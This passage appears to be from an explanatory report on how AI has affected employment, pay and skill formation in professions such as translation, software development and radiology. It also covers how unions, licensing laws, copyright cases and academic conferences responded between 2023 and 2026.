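The two results are compatible if AI has made a general shortage of openings worse for some workers. Canada had such a shortage. *The Weakest Link*, a study of its youth labour market, attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses. Any economic slowdown tends to produce this pattern, because employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

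Reports from other countries mostly resemble the French one. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that attributes young people's difficulty in finding work partly to AI, especially in software development and customer service. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo found that companies had adjusted mainly through hiring. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a review of American research for the European Central Bank, concludes that the effect on total employment has been small but that evidence of harm to particular groups is growing.

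Hosseini and Lichtinger compared employers instead of occupations in a 2025 study summarised by AI World. They used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as having adopted AI if it advertised for people to build AI into its operations. From early 2023 these firms hired far fewer juniors, while their senior employment kept growing. This comparison comes closer to showing what AI does inside a company, though firms that advertise for AI specialists may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

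### Why pay has hardly changed

Autor and Thompson's model of expertise predicts that when machines take over an occupation's simpler tasks, pay rises and employment falls, and that when they take over its hardest tasks, pay falls and more people enter. Since 2022 employment has changed for young workers, but pay has shown neither the predicted rise nor the predicted fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. People who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs. Among young recruits, starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure.

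They suggest that AI may be taking over both simple and expert tasks, so the two effects offset each other. Employers are also slow to change salaries and seldom cut them, so the model's predictions may need more time to show up in pay. The data leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed occupations.

Cheaper production could still create jobs if it lowered prices and customers bought more. Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI. The firms expected higher productivity over the next three years, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, companies will keep much of the early gain, and little of it will create extra demand for workers. Some professions, however,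 have already changed much more than these economy-wide averages suggest.

### Translators

Translation was one of the first professional skills that anyone could use for free. Google Translate gave rough translations long before ChatGPT, and language models now produce fluent first drafts in most widely used languages. Agencies increasingly send translators machine drafts to correct, which is called post-editing, and pay less per word for it than for a new translation.

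Whether post-editing machine translations lowers a translator's income depends on their speed and how much work they can get. A translator who translates 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word would earn $250. At 5 cents a word for post-editing, they would have to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. A fast editor may manage that, but only if the agency has twice as many words to send. The lower rate does not mean the work needs less expertise, because spotting a mistranslation that reads well takes nearly as much knowledge as translating the sentence.

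Economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared American local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. Where use was one percentage point higher, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimated that without machine translation the United States would have created about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate is little guide to the effects of current AI. But it shows that a profession can keep growing for years while a machine takes some of its work.

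The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36 per cent had already lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work had more reason to reply, so the true shares may be lower. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its forecast of employment growth for interpreters and translators, from 20 per cent for 2021–2031 to 2 per cent for 2023–2033.

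The fall in translators' pay fits the expertise model, which predicts lower pay when a job loses its hardest task. But there is little sign of less expert people moving into translation, as they did into stockroom work and taxi driving. A company that needs to read a foreign email can use translation software instead of hiring someone. Translators have kept more of the work where a mistake could do serious harm, as in contracts or medical instructions, and where style matters, as in novels.

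### Freelance writers and illustrators

Changes in demand affect freelancers sooner than employees, because clients can stop giving them work without dismissing anyone. Online marketplaces also record every job and payment. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (2024). In the months after ChatGPT appeared, freelancers who offered writing, editing and similar services got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields, and earned about 5 per cent less. Designers and illustrators lost about 4 per cent of their jobs and 9 per cent of their earnings after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

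Highly rated freelancers lost at least as much as others, which fits the view that AI narrows the gap between experts and everyone else. A client who used to pay extra for clear, correct prose could now get it from a cheaper writer who used software, or from the software alone.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu's *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) found a bigger effect in clients' advertisements on another large marketplace. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing, coding and other work that AI could do had fallen by 21 per cent compared with advertisements for work that needed more human involvement. Advertisements for creating images fell by 17 per cent after image generators were released. The two studies measure different things, and a fall in advertisements need not reduce each remaining freelancer's work by as much, because some freelancers leave when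 work is scarce. Both studies cover only the early months, when the software was much worse than it is now.

The jobs that clients still advertised were slightly more complex and had somewhat larger budgets, as the expertise model predicts for an occupation that loses its simpler tasks. But higher pay per job is of limited help to a freelancer who gets fewer jobs. Demand for text and pictures may well have grown enormously since 2022 if all AI output is counted, but very little of that growth has gone to the people who used to make them.

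### Software developers

AI agents now write, test and correct large amounts of code, as GitHub's $120,000 rewrite of its own software showed. People still decide what to build, divide the project into parts and judge whether the result is good enough. Senior engineers do most of this work, and the statistics differ sharply by age.

The first version of the ADP study, from August 2025, found that employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, shows that employment of older workers in the same occupation was stable or still growing. In Canada, jobs that involve a lot of coding grew at about the same rate as other jobs between late 2022 and the end of 2025, but most of the growth was among people aged 30 to 49, and the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

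Canadian employers have hired far fewer developers since late 2022, and the drop is mainly in jobs that ask for less than three years' experience. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* interprets this less dramatically, as a correction after the pandemic hiring surge. That probably explains much of the drop in 2022 and 2023. It is a weaker explanation for 2026, and it does not apply to young Americans in other jobs exposed to AI, who fell behind even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left developers out.

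Software developers don't fit the expertise model well. Autor and Thompson expected lower starting pay for junior engineers and perhaps more jobs. So far there are fewer jobs, and for a time after 2022 the youngest developers' pay rose slightly faster than that of older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that average pay would rise if companies mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid recruits, even if nobody got a raise. AI may also now do so many of a junior developer's tasks that employers have stopped creating the job, as telephone companies did with local operators.

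### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Hinton's prediction about scans was partly right. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, which detect strokes, lung nodules, broken bones and other conditions. Some match or beat radiologists on the specific test they were designed for. But he was badly wrong about radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, and hospitals could not fill their vacancies. The Mayo Clinic, a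 large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than when Hinton spoke.

This is partly because reading scans is only some of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent just over a third of their time on it, and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. Most AI products also look for only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Even if a hospital bought a program for every condition that has one, it would still need someone to look for the others. A doctor is also generally expected to sign the report, both by law and by insurers.

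Demand has also grown, because an ageing population needs more scans and because doctors ordered more of them when digital systems made reading quicker in the 2000s. Radiology is therefore one of the few professions where the amount of work has clearly risen as the work became quicker to do. Radiologists' rising pay fits the expertise model, since AI has left them the harder parts of the job. But their pay would probably have risen without AI, because the number of scans was growing faster than the number of people qualified to read them.

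Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the direction, but a student who followed his advice in 2016 would have given up one of the best-paid careers in medicine.

### Who trains the next experts?

Junior staff in most professions learn by doing simple work for seniors. A trainee lawyer who checks hundreds of contracts learns to notice when something is odd. The work also pays for the training, because the firm bills clients for the trainee's hours while a senior colleague corrects the mistakes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may now be doing the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

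A firm that stops hiring trainees may notice nothing wrong for years. Suppose it has 100 senior lawyers, of whom four retire each year, and a quarter of its trainees become seniors after six years. It needs 16 trainees a year to replace those who retire. If it cuts this to eight, it will still have 100 seniors six years later, and lower costs. Then the number of seniors starts falling by two a year, and after another ten years it has 80. It cannot then correct the mistake quickly, since a new trainee takes six years to become a senior.

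A firm that stops training juniors could still hire seniors from its rivals, which is the main weakness in leaving the problem to individual employers. The firm that provides training bears the cost, but a competitor can hire the expert it produces. If every firm relies on others to do the training, there will eventually be too few seniors. Polytechnique Insights warns that losing first jobs would stop professionals from passing on their expertise, and argues that AI can amplify expertise but not create it from nothing. AI might become good enough that the shortage doesn't matter, but relying on that is risky in a profession where someone has to recognise the machine's mistakes.

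Some young professionals do learn from AI. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) describes a University of Montreal study in which 26 people aged 22 to 35 logged their AI use for a week and then gave interviews. They used AI to gain knowledge and solve problems as well as to save time, and how much it helped depended on where they worked. Using it generally took up only a small part of their day. The study relied on participants' own accounts, and they may be poor judges of what they failed to learn.

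In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python code library they had not used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

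Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code generally scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65 per cent or more. The participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been keener to learn. The experiment was also short, and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist over months of work. Nor can it show whether programmers who direct AI agents will need the same knowledge. Random assignment still makes it good evidence that people can get a task done with AI without learning from it, a result that a company selling AI coding tools had no commercial reason to want.

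### Can experienced doctors lose a skill?

Workers may lose a skill if a machine does the work for them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

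After the centres introduced AI, they still examined some patients without it. The study compared those examinations, from the first three months, with examinations from the three months before. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it.

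Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, so other explanations are possible. The later patients may have been healthier, and the doctors were much busier, doing 1,382 examinations with and without AI in the second three months, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is also a very short time to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations, though a habit of attention could fade sooner than the knowledge behind it.

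Customer-support agents, by contrast, still did better when their AI tool stopped working, but that tool mainly helped beginners. The Polish doctors were already experts and had little to learn from an AI that drew a box on a screen. The two studies could both be right if AI teaches people who are less skilled than it is and makes everyone else less attentive.

### Employers who changed their minds

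Some companies have found that they cut too far. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Press reports in 2026 described Ford as returning to experienced engineers.

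In 2023 IBM's chief executive expected AI to replace about 7,800 back-office jobs within five years. But in February 2026 its head of human resources said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for software developers. IBM had rewritten the junior jobs so that new developers spent less time on routine coding and more with customers. IBM said it was hiring more beginners because a company that stops hiring them will run short of experienced managers a few years later.

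By contrast, the accounting and consulting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and its global chairman gave AI as a reason, according to Gizmodo. Announcements of either kind are weak evidence. Economists at the French treasury (DG Trésor) note that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they would have made anyway, and a company that wants to look like a good employer has a reason to publicise its hiring. IBM's plan would also do little for the profession as a whole if competitors hired the people IBM trained instead of training their own.

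## How unions and professions have responded to AI, 2023–2026

A company can decide on its own to hire fewer beginners, but it may need a union's agreement, a licence or the right to copy somebody's work before it can use AI as it likes. Hollywood's writers and actors have negotiated contracts, therapists and doctors have licensing laws, and authors have gone to court. Mathematicians and computer scientists cannot stop anyone from using AI to prove a theorem, so some are changing how they judge one another.

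### The writers' contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike did not ban the technology. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the guild's eastern branch, explains the main terms:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's name for writers' work.
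- If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI script to work on, the writer counts as the first writer, not as someone rewriting another person's script.
- The studio must tell the writer if any material it provides contains AI-generated text.
- The studio cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

The rule about first writers removes an obvious way for studios to save money. Suppose a writer earns $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, a studio could save $60,000 by generating a poor first draft with AI and hiring a writer to fix it. Under these terms, however, studios can still use AI for other purposes and employ fewer writers.

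The guild's next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps all of these terms and adds one AI clause (WGA, 2026). If a studio sells a licence to train AI on writers' scripts, it must notify the guild and, if asked, discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The guild can therefore ask for money but has no right to receive it. The clause applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public, so it would not require a studio that trained its own private model to notify the guild.

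The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the guild's summary of the deal fairly light on AI. The writers' health fund was a more urgent problem. According to the summary, a shrinking industry had reduced the number of jobs and strained the fund, which should receive at least $321 million under the new contract. Members who were short of work may well have needed health insurance more than another AI clause.

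A contract with the studios also does not bind AI companies that obtain scripts in other ways. In October 2026 the guild's eastern branch began offering members free software called Cloak, which scrambles a document so that most AI models cannot read it but people still can (Phillips 2026, *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). The software may stop working as models improve.

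### Actors and their digital replicas

Studios can use AI to copy actors' faces and voices. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out what the actors' union won after its 118-day strike. A studio that wants to use a digital replica of an actor in a new scene generally needs the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the use. It must also usually pay the actor for the days they would have worked. If the scene would have taken three days to shoot and the actor earns $2,000 a day, the studio owes the actor $6,000. The studio may still save on sets, crew and travel.

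The actors' 2026 contract, which runs until June 2030, closed several gaps in the 2023 contract. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes. Studios can now make a replica from ordinary film footage, and the contract makes clear that these replicas get the same protection as those made by scanning the actor. A studio can still alter a performance without asking if the result stays within what was "scripted", but this now means a script the actor had received by the time the scene was filmed. Studios could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent, but they will need consent for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027.

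The contract also bars studios from using a replica during a strike if they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's bargaining power as well as its members' pay, because a strike would put much less pressure on studios if they could keep filming with copies of the strikers.

AI-generated performers that don't resemble any identifiable person are harder for the union to deal with, because there is nobody to ask for consent or to pay. The union calls them synthetics, and the best known is the "actress" Tilly Norwood. The 2023 contract required studios that used a synthetic only to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any".

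Before the 2026 talks, many people expected the union to demand a "Tilly tax". A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would have paid an actor, an idea that recalls the musicians' fund of the 1940s. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this unacceptable because studios were not yet using synthetic performers. Instead, the studios stated that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They would also have to show that it adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's lost pay.

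The contract does not define "significant additional value", and a studio might argue that saving a lot of money qualifies. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects a dispute to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage studios. That could plausibly discourage a studio that has already booked actors and studio space for a film, but a producer who plans to use a synthetic performer from the start can allow for the extra month.

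SAG-AFTRA members approved the deal in June 2026 with 91.42 per cent of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19 per cent of those eligible voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). In October they ratified television animation contracts that again expanded the AI terms (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

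### Paying for generated speech in video games

Video-game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 and approved a new agreement a year later, with 95.04 per cent of votes in favour, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025). Paying performers by the day would not work well, because a game can contain far more speech than a film and AI can generate new lines while someone is playing.

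The agreement therefore sets a price for each line of generated speech. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that a line is roughly ten words, so a company that uses a replica of an actor's voice to produce 3,000 words owes payment for about 300 lines. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. The minimum pay for a chatbot that speaks in the actor's voice during play is 7.5 times the standard rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

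For most uses in future games, companies cannot get consent when they hire an actor and must negotiate it later. This protects newcomers who might sign anything to get a first job. Actors can also suspend their consent during a strike.

The biggest gap in the agreement concerns voices that nobody recognises. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) points out that the rules on replicas apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, a phrase the agreement does not define. A company that used an actor's voice to create a different-sounding one might owe nothing. Companies may also make replicas from recordings outside the agreement, such as a podcast interview. They still need consent, but for most uses the actor has to negotiate the fee, which helps stars much more than unknown actors.

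### Licences for therapists, doctors and lawyers

A union contract applies only to employers that sign it, while a licensing law applies to everyone who offers the service in a state. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and some note-taking, with the client's written consent if they record the session. AI may not conduct therapy, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it produces. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. The law covers services offered as therapy, so people in Illinois can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot.

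In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The software cannot prescribe a new drug, and the trial excludes addictive painkillers and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew prescriptions by itself and refer doubtful cases to a doctor. The American Medical Association warned that AI could put patients at risk if doctors were not involved.

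Checking 250 renewals is useful but could miss a low rate of serious errors. Even if the doctors found none, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The state would need to keep checking a sample after the software started working alone.

American states also ban the unauthorised practice of law, which generally includes advising someone on their own case. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas applied the ban to Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases. Texas legislators exempted such programs within months, as long as the programs clearly stated that they were not a substitute for a lawyer.

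Generative AI is harder to fit into these rules because it answers questions about the user's own situation. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had already settled. If courts accepted this argument, AI companies might have to stop their chatbots from giving legal help, including to people who could not afford a lawyer.

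The case for licensing is that customers often cannot tell good advice from bad until it's too late. In a Stanford-led study of AI therapy, Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots a message from someone who had just lost a job and wanted to know which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. Some named bridges, missing the possible risk of suicide. A therapist who did that could lose their licence. A faulty chatbot could repeat the mistake with thousands of people.

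The opposing case is that licences keep prices and incomes high. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed workers. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing had improved quality in only two. A ban on AI therapy also hurts people who would get no other treatment. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 51 per cent, considerably more than in a group on a waiting list. But researchers monitored the chatbot's messages, and it is easier to outperform a waiting list than another treatment.

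Both cases have merit, because the same rule can protect patients as well as therapists' incomes. The licensing studies compared people with other people, so they do not show that an untested chatbot is safe. Governments can also protect the public without reserving the work for professionals. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, required the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. A rule against untested claims would not stop a company from selling a legal service that worked.

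### What the copyright cases paid for

Copyright protects the words an expert has written but not the facts, ideas or methods in them. An AI company therefore needs no permission to use a lawyer's knowledge, but may need permission to copy the lawyer's text. Two American cases illustrate this difference.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors are lawyers who write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search tool, but Thomson Reuters would not sell it a licence. Ross instead trained its software on about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers bought from another company, whose lawyers had used the headnotes to write them.

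In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Fair use allows some copying without permission, but Bibas rejected that defence, mainly because Ross was trying to compete with Westlaw. Ross appealed. That November, the actors' union and both branches of the writers' guild joined a brief supporting the ruling, according to the WGAE guide. Bibas had noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, so his decision was only a partial guide to cases about chatbots.

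The ruling protected Thomson Reuters, not the editors whose expertise went into the headnotes. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, so any damages would go to Thomson Reuters. Ross had already closed in 2021 because it could not afford the lawsuit.

Authors did better against Anthropic because it had pirated their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of them from pirate websites to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, which came to roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books before legal fees. For most trade books, the author and publisher were to split the money equally by default, leaving about $1,500 for the author. The settlement paid nothing for books whose copyright had not been registered in time.

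The settlement compensated authors for past piracy. It does not license future training, and authors will not receive more as more people use Claude. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which Alsup considered lawful. Under his ruling, an AI company could train on a surgical textbook for the price of one copy, so the surgeon who wrote it would receive almost nothing. Other judges may disagree.

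### Theorems that anyone can prove

Mathematicians don't need a licence, and nobody can own a theorem. They compete instead for credit, which brings them jobs and grants. By late 2026, AI was producing new results quickly enough to undermine that system.

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If roads between three towns would cost $3 million, $4 million and $5 million, the cheapest solution is to build the first two. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to find the answer in linear time, meaning that doubling the number of possible links about doubles the time needed, but only by making random choices. The new paper gives a linear-time method that doesn't use random choices, solving a problem that had been open for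 decades.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the paper's statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified the work. A few years earlier, the person who found the main idea would have received most of the credit. Their work was like what a careful editor might have done, though editing this proof still took expertise that few people have.

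STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video.

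Despite the limit, STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of its two previous meetings. The videos may be more useful because it is harder to explain a proof one doesn't understand, though an author could read out a script written by AI. Making submissions public with names attached also gives people a reason not to send in weak work.

Hiring committees can test a candidate's understanding by asking follow-up questions. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow 2026) discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that would limit how much recent work committees consider. They would look at no more than three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove most of the reward for publishing dozens of AI-written papers. It would also favour people who were publishing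 before July 2026, because the limit does not apply to their older work, whereas a student who starts research in 2027 could present only three papers.

Universities have good reason to value understanding, since they hire people to teach and to choose worthwhile problems, while a company that only wants a faster algorithm has less reason to care whether the author can explain it.

### Pay, jobs, entry and credit

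The four responses protect different things:

| Response | What it protects best | What it leaves open | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union contracts | Pay and consent | The number of jobs | To October 2028 for video games and mid-2030 for film |
| Licensing laws | Licensed workers' jobs and pay | People who use general chatbots instead | Until the law changes |
| Copyright | Payment for copied text | Knowledge learned from lawful copies | One payment in the Anthropic case |
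| New academic rules | Credit for understanding | Who or what finds the idea | Until conferences and universities change them |

Jobs are the hardest thing to protect by contract. New York's newspaper printers won lifetime jobs in 1974, but writers and actors move from project to project and have no permanent job for a studio to guarantee. Even the rules on digital replicas pay only the actor. If a replica replaces three days of filming, the camera crew and make-up artists lose three days' work without compensation.

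Licensing protects jobs better, but that protection can weaken even if no law is repealed. If a state requires a doctor to approve every AI decision, one doctor might be able to approve hundreds a day. The law would still require a doctor, but the work would need fewer of them, so newly licensed doctors would find fewer openings.

Most of these responses do the least for people trying to enter a profession. Studios are more likely to replace unknown actors than stars whom audiences pay to see, and unknown actors get started in small parts. The settlement with Anthropic pays people who have already published books. STOC's limit on submissions may help newcomers get noticed among people who produce papers in bulk, but it does not create academic jobs.

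Contracts also become outdated quickly. The actors' 2023 terms defined one kind of replica as requiring the actor's physical participation, and within three years the union had to add replicas made without it. The contracts signed in 2026 last four years instead of the usual three, so AI will have an extra year to improve before the unions can renegotiate. In the actors' case, the studios suggested the longer term. A vague phrase such as "significant additional value" may help the union, because an arbitrator could apply it in 2029 to a technology that nobody had in mind in 2026. But the studios will be as free as the union to argue about what it means.
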